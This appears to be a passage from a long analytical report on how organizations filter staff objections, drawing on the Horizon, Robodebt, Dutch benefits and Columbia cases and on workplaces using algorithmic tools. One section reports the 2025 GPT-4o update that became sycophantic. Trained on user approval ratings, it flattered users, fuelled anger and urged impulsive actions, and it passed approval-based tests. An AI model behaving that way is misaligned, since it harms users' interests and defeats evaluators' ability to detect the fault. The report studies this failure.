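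Each answer made some sense by itself. Helpline staff knew the branch procedures, so they looked for mistakes in following them. The helpdesk presumably didn't want to open a software investigation every time someone miscounted the till, so it wanted the helpline to rule out user error first. But for four weeks, the helpdesk didn't treat the helpline's failure to find a mistake as ruling one out. The case moved forward only when a helpdesk worker noticed how many earlier calls there had been and wrote down that the Post Office could find no user error.

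On 13 February the helpdesk found that Castleton had failed one day to close off the list of cheques, so the same cheques appeared on the next day's list. Anne Chambers, the support specialist who later took the case, told the inquiry that the helpdesk had probably dealt with this mistake correctly, but that the mistake had no effect on the cash. Because the helpdesk had solved a problem, it could close the call even though five weeks of losses were still unexplained.

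Chambers received the case on 26 February, worked on it for about five hours and closed it that afternoon after finding no system fault. She concentrated on the last couple of weeks of data because she thought an ongoing fault would be easiest to see there. Under questioning, she accepted that she might have missed a different fault in the earlier weeks.

By then, some of the evidence was out of reach. Her team could readily use branch data from only the previous 35 or 42 days (she could not remember which limit applied at the time), and the first reported loss was 43 days old. When Castleton first reached Fujitsu, on 28 January, either limit would have covered all three losses. Reports comparing the branch's totals with those at the data center were kept for only about two weeks. An archive held older transactions, but her team had no access to its servers. The four weeks of referrals therefore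 delayed the investigation and reduced what it could find.

Chambers also searched for earlier technical files about the branch and found none. She agreed that this was because nobody had referred Castleton's calls to her team. An engineer who had seen only that search result could have concluded that Marine Drive had no history of trouble.

The Post Office later sued Castleton for the money, and Chambers gave evidence on its behalf in 2006. Castleton lost and went bankrupt. He had also appealed internally to a Post Office manager named John Jones. The procedure allowed for an interview, further inquiries and new information. But Jones told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry in September 2023 that he had heard only three subpostmasters' appeals in his career, and that only Castleton's was about Horizon. Even if Jones treated that appeal fairly, he couldn't have seen a pattern of Horizon complaints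 from it alone.

Investigators and lawyers also kept complaints separate from one another. The BBC's coverage of the inquiry describes a letter in which the Post Office's solicitors refused to give Anne Nield, a subpostmistress, details of other complaints about Horizon. In another case, the investigator Stephen Bradshaw said that Grant Allen, whom the Post Office prosecuted over a shortfall of about £11,000, had made no calls for help. Bradshaw also admitted that he had not known the correct helpline at the time. A court overturned Allen's conviction in 2022.

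### What executives heard about Horizon

By 2009, enough subpostmasters were blaming Horizon for their losses that the Post Office wanted a technical answer. Fujitsu's Gareth Jenkins told colleagues that a manager had requested a paper for "refuting claims by postmasters." Commenting on the draft, Chambers wrote that staff normally deleted a branch computer's corrupted transaction store and let it rebuild from another copy, "but probably don't want to say that!" The version for the Post Office described the checks that detect corruption but left out this repair.

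Chambers told the inquiry that the repair was the clean way to fix the problem and that she could not remember why she had written this. She had thought Horizon was generally robust, though not in every case. The omission may have been harmless, but a paper written to refute the claims was unlikely to include cases where they might be right.

An exchange in 2010 shows another reason why doubts stayed low in the hierarchy. For a time, the people closest to the evidence had a reason to record as little as possible. Chambers's manager wanted a formal record of the checks her team made on branch data for legal cases, because emailed requests got lost when someone was on leave, but worried that such records could lead to support staff having to testify. A security analyst replied that Chambers had been "fully shielded" from the Post Office's litigation and that Fujitsu did not tell the Post Office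 who had done the checks. The team later moved to formal records, and Chambers said she had known nothing of the discussion.

Reports to senior people often started from the same assumption as the 2009 paper. In 2010 Rod Ismay, who ran the Post Office's branch accounting, sent executives a report defending Horizon against its critics. He later told the inquiry that the managing director had asked for the reasons to be confident, not for a balanced investigation. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at the Post Office's outside solicitors, advised that Jenkins had given evidence for prosecutions without disclosing bugs he knew about. Alice Perkins, then the board's chair, told the inquiry she had not known of this advice. In 2016 a later chair, Tim Parker, received a review that recommended further investigation. On legal advice, he did not share it with the rest of the board. Lawyers often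 restrict who sees their advice because wide circulation can weaken an organization's right to keep it out of court. As a result, an objection can reach fewer people once a lawyer has agreed with it.

The inquiry has not yet published its conclusions on these events. Volume 1 of its final report, published in July 2025, covered the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, which the chair wanted to report on as soon as possible (The Independent, *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*). The other five volumes will appear together and were still "some months away" at the time of the latest update cited here (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). Until then, the account above rests on documents and on witnesses recalling events up to 19 years old.

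### Robodebt's missing legal advice

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had income figures for the whole year. Robodebt spread the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging gives $1,000 a fortnight, so this person appears to have hidden $13,000 of income while on benefits. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, lists among its central findings that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in social security law.

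The Department of Human Services ran the payments and proposed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. Staff in both departments had doubts before the scheme existed. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, was uneasy in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy experts, lawyers or outsiders. A director, Jason Ryman, agreed with her but felt under time pressure to push the proposal forward.

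Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the department's position was that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a briefing that included this objection, but the proposal he took to cabinet left it out. The New Daily (2022) reported that Morrison blamed departmental staff for the omission and told the Commission that if the advice had come forward, "we would not be sitting here today". Cabinet could not ask about a legal problem that its paper didn't mention, and Morrison, the only person there who had signed the earlier briefing, said he had relied on the later document.

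The advice was left out again in 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme and asked Social Services for documents. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Serena Wilson, a senior official there, intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. Wilson omitted the 2014 advice from the first reply. In the second, Wilson wrote that Human Services had adjusted its use of averaging after Social Services raised concerns, so Social Services had dropped its earlier position. The commission found that Wilson knew this was misleading. According to Canberra Daily, the commission found serious corrupt conduct by Wilson and another official, Mark Withnell, and cleared the other people the Royal Commission had referred to it, including Morrison.

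The Ombudsman's staff were unconvinced by the legal advice they received from Social Services. A draft of their report included wording about the scheme's legality, but the final version did not. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, said the team was concerned but "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view". The Royal Commission, as quoted in The Canberra Times, listed at least seven reasons to doubt that the scheme was legal and suggested that Glenn should have either resolved the issue or kept the wording. The office seems to have thought it needed a firm opposing opinion before it could mention the problem at all. It could have accurately reported that its staff had serious doubts, which would have given readers information the departments had not.

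Other lawyers' doubts stopped inside the departments. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, deputy general counsel at Human Services, told the Commission he had raised concerns in 2017, but no action followed. In 2018 Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice, and the firm's draft concluded that the law did not support the scheme's use of averaging. The department never had the draft finalized and never gave it to its secretary, its most senior official, who said she learned of it only in November 2019. Lawyers Weekly reports that Commissioner Catherine Holmes called this practice of leaving advice in draft an "alarming feature" of the scheme.

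The frontline warnings are harder to trace. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes how anonymous staff told the Commission that they and their bosses had known the debts were unlawful. Those staff were writing after the scheme had collapsed, and it is hard to check what they believed or said while it was running. One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, did object at the time, in a 2017 email to the secretary of Human Services, but the scheme continued to use averaging for more than two years afterward.

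The evidence of what senior people heard is better. Karen Harfield, a manager at Human Services, discussed the scheme's problems with "maybe a dozen or more" directors. Yet Harfield wrote in an email to a superior that the method of assessing income had not changed and that the department used averaging only as a last resort. Harfield agreed at the Commission that this was wrong and said, "It was the way that it was described to me". If so, the false description could reach the top through people who believed it. A caseworker who wrote that the new method was producing false debts would then have contradicted a reassurance that managers had already passed on in good faith.

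The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended consulting frontline staff when designing new programs and giving them better ways to send feedback. These changes would have helped Taylor and the caseworkers, but probably not the lawyers, whose written advice had already reached officials with the authority to pass it on.

### A Dutch memo that vanished from later inquiries

In 2014 the Dutch tax authority stopped the childcare benefits of several hundred parents who used the same childminding agency, which it suspected of fraud. Officials called the case CAF 11 Hawaii. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist who advised the authority's benefits division, wrote a memo recommending compensation for the parents, but the division did not follow her advice. According to a record of a committee debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the memo surfaced only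 in 2020, while a parliamentary committee was preparing its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice").

The memo had a short route to the people who could act on it. It dates from 13 March 2017, and the benefits division held an away day on the 14th. Two working group meetings that seem to have come out of the away day followed on 16 and 23 March. Parliament later asked how the memo had figured in those two meetings, and the government's replies appear in *Herziene antwoorden op de op 21 oktober jl. gestelde vragen*. Within ten days of the memo, the division had held three meetings at which it could have taken up the advice.

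The consultancy PwC later reconstructed what happened, and a draft of its report sets out the division director's reasons. One was that the memo agreed with a ruling by the Council of State, a high administrative court, and with an investigation by the National Ombudsman, both of which carried more political and administrative weight. Another was that the division had already dealt with some of the memo's points. For example, it no longer suspended benefits before asking parents for evidence.

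An official whose policy is already changing may reasonably see little point in another document arguing for the change. But the memo also recommended compensation, which the director's answer didn't address. Better treatment of future claimants did nothing for parents who had already lost their benefits.

After that, the memo was missing from later reviews of the case. According to a draft of PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo Palmen’* (2021), government auditors did not receive the minutes of the away day, and so missed any reference to the memo they might have contained. The official responsible could give no reason for leaving them out. An advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner also examined the case. An official who knew of the memo told PwC that giving it to the committee had not seemed obvious, because the committee was mainly looking for a way to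 compensate parents and was less concerned with the past. In November 2019 the committee recommended the same compensation that the memo's author had recommended in 2017.

This could happen without anyone hiding the memo. PwC found that people began calling it the "Palmen memo" only in late 2020, so outsiders could not have requested it by that name earlier. In July 2019 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws requested, among other things, documents sent to political leaders since January 2017, but a search for those documents will miss an objection that never reached the leaders. The memo came up once, in passing, in March 2020, when a legal coordinator commenting on a draft mentioned that the division had rejected a proposal in 2017 to stop the CAF 11 case. A colleague then asked for the document.

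It is still unclear how far up the memo went. Two members of parliament who studied PwC's report for the Tweede Kamer found that it did not establish what top officials and politicians did about the advice, and they passed the matter to a later inquiry. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag* (2022), the state secretary agreed that acting on the memo in March 2017 could have prevented much misery. Palmen became the state secretary responsible for the parents' compensation in December 2024. RTL Nieuws has since reported on another memo and on complaints by parents' lawyers that the authorities still don't hand over underlying files, even when asked.

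### What intermediaries did to the objections

Some ways of handling an objection recur in at least two of the cases:

| What intermediaries did | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated a pattern as one person's error | Help desks and investigators looked for mistakes at each branch | Internal legal advice assumed that people with averaged debts had failed to report income | No clear example |
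| Sent it to a procedure that could not resolve it | Each help desk referred Castleton to the other | Reviews and tribunals cancelled individual debts but left the rule in place | Unclear |
| Kept it out of the formal record | Fujitsu staff requested checks by informal email | Social Services left outside legal advice in draft | Auditors did not get the away-day minutes |
| Let the system's owner judge it | Fujitsu wrote the paper on Horizon's reliability | The Ombudsman relied on the departments' account of the law | The benefits division judged a memo about its own conduct |
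| Softened the wording | The paper left out how staff repaired corrupted data | The Ombudsman's report dropped its wording on legality | The 2020 comment mentioned stopping the case but not compensation |
| Treated it as already dealt with | The helpdesk closed a call after explaining the cheques | An official told the Ombudsman that averaging had been adjusted | The director said the division had already acted on some points |

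Blaming the individual was most explicit in Robodebt. The Royal Commission found that some internal advice assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. Anyone who reasons this way will count each false debt as another dishonest claimant and see growing complaints as confirmation that the scheme is needed. The assumption was weaker in Castleton's case, since Fujitsu's helpdesk eventually recorded that the Post Office had found no user error, but people returned to it later. The Dutch memo was about a whole group of parents from the start, so nobody could easily reduce it to one person's mistake.

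A fair procedure may still be unable to give the objector the answer they need. From 2017, some tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services accepted those decisions in the individual cases and didn't appeal, so no higher body tested the rule until a case reached the Federal Court, where the government conceded in 2019. The people who won no longer had a debt, and the department never had to defend the method. Castleton's internal appeal was similarly limited, because a manager could reconsider one contract but not the software.

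Of the three cases, only Robodebt involved leaving advice in draft. In the other two, the documents were either finished or never written. In all three, the objection never became an official record that other people would find or have to answer. Leaving advice in draft is the mildest of these practices in one respect, because the text survives and an inquiry can later read it, while a check that someone requested by email and never logged may leave nothing to find.

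Letting the owner judge the complaint is the clearest of these in all three cases, but also the hardest to avoid. Fujitsu's engineers understood Horizon better than anyone else, so any serious investigation had to include them. The problem arose when the owner's answer was the only one. Modern AI may make this worse, because a company that buys a model often has nobody who can check the vendor's explanation.

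The Ombudsman's report gives good evidence that objections were softened, but the evidence elsewhere is weaker. Chambers's remark makes the omission in the Horizon paper look deliberate, but Jenkins may have had reasons for it other than softening an objection. The 2020 Dutch comment was one line about an old proposal, and its writer may just have been brief.

Filtering may be hardest to detect later when an objection is treated as already dealt with. An auditor looking for unanswered objections will find the rejected ones, but a closed call or a letter about completed changes looks like success. In each case there was something to point to, whether a solved cheque problem, a supposed adjustment or a real reform. To see that the answer was incomplete, someone would have to compare it with the original objection.

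These practices all have ordinary uses. Most reports of a missing £50 at a shop counter probably come from miscounting, lawyers need drafts, and managers should tell people when they have fixed a problem. A sample of mistaken objections would no doubt show people handling them the same way, without causing harm or prompting an inquiry.

### Why people pass up less than they know

Three scandals cannot establish why people pass on a weaker message, but researchers have studied this in ordinary workplaces. For *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read asked managers and their bosses how difficult various problems in the managers' work were. He treated disagreement between a manager and their boss as a sign that the boss had an inaccurate picture. The boss's picture was less accurate when the manager was keener on promotion, especially if the manager did not trust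 the boss. This fits Tullock's assumption that officials choose what to report partly with their careers in mind.

The measure has a weakness, because two people can disagree about how hard a problem is without either concealing anything. Ambitious managers may also see their problems as easier. Still, trust would be less likely to matter if these disagreements were only differences of opinion.

In *Distortion of Communication in Hierarchical Relationships* (1986), Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani found that employees who thought their supervisor withheld information from them reported distorting more of what they told the supervisor. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, because employees who already dislike a boss may give negative answers to both kinds of question. But it suggests that a manager who wants frank objections should look at what staff hear from their superiors.

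The inquiries found motives that neither study measured. Ryman was short of time, Fujitsu's support managers feared having to testify, and Harfield seems to have believed what she wrote. An organization that promoted people purely on merit and had excellent relations between bosses and staff could still lose objections for any of these reasons.

### Staff who rewrite what the machine recommends

Intermediaries also change the AI's recommendations on their way down, which affects what anyone can object to. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is based on 31 months of fieldwork with the Dutch police, who used a learning algorithm called the Crime Anticipation System. The system used 47 variables about neighborhoods and past crimes to predict where and when burglaries and similar crimes were likely, and marked the risky places on a map.

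Police managers never really looked at the map. They left that to intelligence officers, who until then had been low-status office staff searching databases. At first, the officers copied every prediction into a long list, which the managers found too vague to use. The officers then began to edit, cutting the average list from 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two. If an area had had no burglaries the week before, they deleted its burglary predictions. They also added details from police files, such as outdated locks or the names of possible suspects, without knowing whether these had anything to do with the prediction.

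The officers reported what looked like faults to the data scientists who had built the system, so the system's owner judged the complaints, as with Horizon. The officers worked out that the system seemed to count a burglary as happening at 8 a.m. when the resident knew only that it had happened between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. This would explain why it predicted so many burglaries in the morning. When they suggested another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. Another officer pointed out that the system predicted car break-ins where cars were not allowed, and a data scientist answered that the place was a parking area.

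The officers then stopped objecting and replaced the predictions. They had a simple spreadsheet tool built to show past crime patterns, based their advice on it and on their own judgment, and used the official system at most as a check. The managers didn't know this, and the head of the intelligence department thought the officers should keep these choices from the managers. The managers often looked at their phones during presentations and usually followed the advice. By the end, the officers presented it on a single slide with no source.

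The officers' advice may have been better than the model's, since they knew the area and could explain how their own tool worked. But the managers had already credited the algorithm with much of a 47 percent fall in burglaries, which won the station an award, while the officers were heavily editing its output. The fall may have had nothing to do with the algorithm or the edits. If those managers had later needed to decide whether to keep the system, they would have judged it partly by recommendations it had not made. The officers' objection changed what the police did every week but had not reached anyone with authority over the system.

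Loan officers at a large German bank disguised an AI system's decisions in a different way. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a field study of the bank from 2019 to 2025. The AI approved or rejected loans by itself. The officers could not override it but had to explain its decisions to customers. The system gave the officers a few bullet points, which they often couldn't understand. The bullet points might list an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans.

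The officers worried that admitting their confusion would make them look less expert. They instead gave customers familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history or stricter income requirements, even when the AI's recommendation wasn't based on them. Some customers noticed that the explanation didn't match their finances, and some moved to another bank. But the same researchers also studied recruiters at a consumer goods company who enthusiastically adopted a selection tool, and they concluded that employees' responses to AI depend largely on whom they answer to and have to convince.

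The bank's customers were in a poor position to object. A customer who is told that the problem is a weak credit history will probably send in proof of a good one. If credit history played no part in the decision, the proof changes nothing, and the bank receives a complaint about a rule its system doesn't use. The loan officer had seen an explanation that made no sense for this customer and so had a good reason to question the system, but had spent the meeting hiding the problem from the customer.

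## Dashboards, metrics and summaries

The Dutch intelligence officers and the German loan officers chose what to leave out. An objection can also be missing from a report without anyone choosing to omit it, because whoever designed the report had already decided what to count, how to group it and when to show a warning.

### How 96 percent agreement can hide a ward that rejects the tool

Suppose a hospital uses a tool that recommends drug doses on 20 wards, and the monthly dashboard shows that staff accepted 96 percent of its recommendations. One ward treats dialysis patients, and its nurses think the tool ignores how dialysis removes drugs from the blood. (The example is invented.)

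| | Recommendations | Rejected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis ward | 160 | 120 | 25% |
| Other 19 wards | 4,840 | 80 | 98.3% |
| Whole hospital | 5,000 | 200 | 96% |

The overall acceptance rate is an average weighted by the number of recommendations each ward receives. The dialysis ward receives 3.2 percent of them, so it can lower the average by at most about three points. If its staff rejected all 160, the hospital's rate would still be 95.2 percent, and a traffic light that turns amber below 95 percent would stay green.

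The reasons for rejection could reveal the problem, but the software only lets users choose from "patient preference", "clinical judgment", "data entry error" and "other". A dialysis nurse picks "clinical judgment", and so does a doctor elsewhere who just prefers a familiar dose. The menu has no option for "this happens with every patient here", so the database records the nurses' objection to the system as 120 objections to individual cases that look unrelated.

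By the next month, the nurses who objected have given up and stopped opening the recommendations. The software therefore logs no rejections from their ward, which raises the agreement rate on the hospital's dashboard to 98.3 percent.

Listing every ward separately would expose this problem. Dialysis staff rejected 120 recommendations, when about three would be expected at the other wards' rate, and that difference is too large to be chance. But a ward that rejected two of five recommendations would also look alarming, and that might be chance. Organizations often hide small groups because of such noise, or to protect privacy, and a rule that hid wards with fewer than 200 recommendations would hide the dialysis ward. Comparing each ward's rejections with the number expected there would avoid most of the noise. The comparison would justify asking the dialysis nurses about their rejections,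 though it would not show that they are right.

### What a low override rate can mean

The override rate would be hard to interpret even with a detailed breakdown. In each of the three invented organizations below, staff override 40 of every 1,000 recommendations.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Accurate tool | Staff who defer to the tool | Staff afraid to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed recommendations | 30 | 200 | 200 |
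| Recommendations staff privately think are wrong | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Overrides | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Overrides that are correct | 27 | 36 | 30 |
| Flawed recommendations that staff follow | 3 | 164 | 170 |

A manager who sees only the number of overrides cannot tell these organizations apart. Checking whether the overrides were correct would mislead the manager further, because the organization with the accurate tool would rank last, with 68 percent correct against 90 and 75 percent at the other two. Staff who defer to a tool may override only its most blatant errors, so most of their few overrides would be correct.

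The manager needs the first two rows. Blind expert assessments of a random sample would provide the first, and Australia's aged care tool needs them too. For the second, someone staff trust could ask them what they privately think of a random sample of the recommendations they accepted. Both methods cost money and the override rate is free, which probably explains why organizations rely on it.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that agencies should have to show evidence that human oversight of an algorithm works before they rely on it. An override rate alone can't provide that evidence, whether it is high or low.

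Polish job centres used a tool from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for, and staff rarely changed its results. The tool was a points system, not machine learning. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), staff entered answers from a computer-based interview, and each answer scored from 0 to 8. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that one question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 fixed answers. The tool put 33 percent of people in the third profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that this profile excluded them from most programs, with no possibility of appeal.

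Staff seldom changed the tool's profiles, but not necessarily because they agreed with them. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. Some of them may have thought the profiles were correct but no help with clients they already knew. According to GISWatch, some staff treated the computer as the final authority, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. The rules also made an assigned profile difficult to change, HIIG notes, so some staff who disagreed may have decided that it wasn't worth trying.

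Like the Australian assessors, staff could also express disagreement by changing the inputs. They sometimes adjusted the profile to suit the client, and with 22 possible answers to a single question, choosing a different one could be easier than contesting the result. Saved copies of each interview would help measure how often this happened. If staff often changed an answer after seeing the profile, or if a suspiciously large number of people scored just enough to avoid the third profile, the low rate of formal changes would be weak evidence that staff agreed with the tool. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the legislation behind the tool in 2018, and the government stopped using it the following year.

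Police in Spain use the VioGén system to score the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner or former partner will suffer more violence, so mistakes can be fatal. Officers can overrule the score, but officials told The New York Times in 2024 that officers accepted it about 95 percent of the time.

The easiest figure to add would be how often officers raised scores and how often they lowered them. Fear of dismissing a warning could explain why officers accept high scores they doubt, but not why they accept low ones. For the low scores, a second officer could assess a sample of cases without seeing the score, and researchers could check how many of the women suffered further violence. Checking for further violence would be less informative for high scores, because the police protection that follows a high score may prevent an attack.

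### Testers who thought a model felt "slightly off"

In April 2025 OpenAI had to weigh its testers' vague concern about an AI against good results from automated measurements. This was not an override in the usual sense, because the testers disagreed with measurements of an AI rather than with advice an AI had given them. But OpenAI's managers were in much the same position as a hospital manager whose dashboard shows no problems when a nurse is uneasy.

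The release was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed it. Automated tests covered skills such as math and coding, and separate tests covered safety. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to each new model, informally called a "vibe check", to catch problems that the other tests might miss.

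OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. They did not specifically flag sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it launched the model because users had reacted well.

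The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had added a training signal for this update based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests counted the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to get approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good. The testers' impressions were not based on these ratings, so they were more informative than their vagueness suggested.

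OpenAI says that launching was the wrong call and that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measurements, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Testers may well feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out fine, and the company doesn't say how many testers had doubts or how often such doubts had proved right before. It also describes the decision as a choice between launching and withholding the update, when it could have delayed the launch. The testers' sense that something was "slightly off" was a good reason to spend a few more days finding out what they had noticed, even if it was a weak reason to cancel the release.

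Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an extra phase for some updates in which volunteers would try the model early. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to publish known limitations with each update. It also committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This is probably the most important change for testers, because until then it was mainly safety tests that could formally block a launch. Someone at OpenAI still has to decide which testers' impressions are serious enough to block one.

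### How NASA's doubts about Columbia disappeared

In January 2003, NASA engineers had a much more specific concern, about a large piece of insulating foam that had struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch. That concern also got lost. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) published many of the emails, meeting transcripts and slides from the flight.

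The engineers estimated the damage with Crater, an equation descended from one that Apollo engineers had used for tiny meteoroids. No AI was involved. The equation is

$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here $p$ is how deep the debris penetrates a heat-protection tile. $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and $V$ is its speed at right angles to the tile. $V^*$ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density. The equation gives a depth for debris of any size, but the result doesn't show whether anyone has tested the equation at that size. Engineers had tested Crater on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, while the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches.

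Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles themselves, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath to extreme heat. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and took no account of the tiles' denser lower layer, though they knew this argument was sound only for small debris. For the panels on the wing's leading edge, they used a similar equation based on tests with ice. It predicted that ice would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and in one scenario the foam struck a panel at 21 degrees. The analysts judged that foam would not break through because it is lighter than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody took the analysis further. The foam had critically damaged the leading edge, according to the board's findings as reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

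The engineers wanted pictures of the wing, which the military might have been able to take. Their requests went to managers by three routes. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the analysis, wrote on 21 January that without better images the answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". The next morning a manager asked a Defense Department representative to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked several managers, but not the engineers analyzing the strike, whether there was a "requirement" for images. None of the managers knew of one, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

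The engineers took the cancellation as a direct answer to their own request. One of the team's leaders had heard that managers would seek images only for a "mandatory need". But the engineers needed images to learn more about the damage, and until they knew more, they couldn't prove how badly they needed the images. "Mandatory" was a fixed category, and their strong and reasonable wish for images did not qualify.

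Another pair of categories made the strike seem more ordinary. NASA called an event "in-family" if it resembled past experience and "out-of-family" if it did not. The strike was out-of-family at first, but managers kept comparing it with earlier foam losses, and by 22 January a safety official had heard that it was in-family. A more senior safety official left the decision about images to the shuttle's managers.

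Most of the engineers' remaining doubts disappeared over the next two days:

| Time | Form | What remained of the doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Team meeting | The engineers discussed a slide supporting their wish for images, then dropped it |
| 24 January, 7:00 a.m. | 40-minute briefing to the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room | They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that Crater was far outside its tested range |
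| 24 January, 8:00 a.m. meeting | About three minutes of discussion in the Mission Management Team, without the slides | The manager mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about size, place and angle, but not Crater's range or the wish for images |
| 24 January, 8:59 a.m. | Log entry | No safety problem apparent, but tile repairs likely |
| Later | Official minutes | No mention of the strike |

The slides had already made the doubts hard to find. One was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Only its last line showed that the team then estimated the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, analyzed the slide for the investigation and suggested that the title should have called the models irrelevant. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", whose meanings ranged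 from a barely detectable effect to damage that would kill everyone.

The managers did hear the engineers' conclusion that their limited analysis did not show a safety problem, and several engineers confirmed on 27 January that they agreed there was none. But "our analysis does not show a problem" is a much weaker statement than "there is no problem", and how much weaker depends on the quality of the analysis. The managers had lost most of the information they needed to judge that quality. Some had also made up their minds early. An email to the crew on 23 January, before the briefing, stated that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

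The managers had reasons for turning down the images. According to notes taken at the time, Ham thought nobody could do anything about any damage the pictures revealed, and managers remembered earlier pictures as poor. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do, and no evidence that anyone had tried to learn.

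### Reports that lean towards good news

Robert Daugherty, an engineer at another NASA center, used a simulator after hours to test whether Columbia could land with two flat tires. The simulations suggested that a landing was survivable but very dangerous. The favorable results went to a wide group of engineers, while only Daugherty's managers and a few selected engineers saw the worst ones. Someone who received only the favorable results would have been too optimistic, even though none of those results were false.

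The same habit is common in routine reports on software projects. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, surveyed project managers and found that they biased their reports 60 percent of the time. The bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Using a mathematical model, Snow and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 15 percent of the biased reports described the project's status accurately. (A biased report can still be accurate if the manager had misjudged the project in the other direction.)

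These are managers' accounts of their own reporting on ordinary software projects, so the true rate of bias could be higher or lower. But organizations usually introduce AI tools as software projects, so a staff objection may reach senior people as one line in a status report, written by the person whose job is to get the tool running on time. That person might mark a complaint from the dialysis ward amber instead of red, expecting to fix it soon. If pessimistic reports raise several false alarms, executives may also start to discount the real ones.

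### Letting a language model summarize the objections

A hospital can now have a language model summarize 200 written complaints, more than most managers would read, and sort them by urgency. Nobody seems to have measured how well this preserves employees' objections to AI tools, but researchers have tested related tasks, mostly summarizing public opinion and medical records.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, represent people's opinions. To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The models summarized the opinions, and a separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented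 each opinion.

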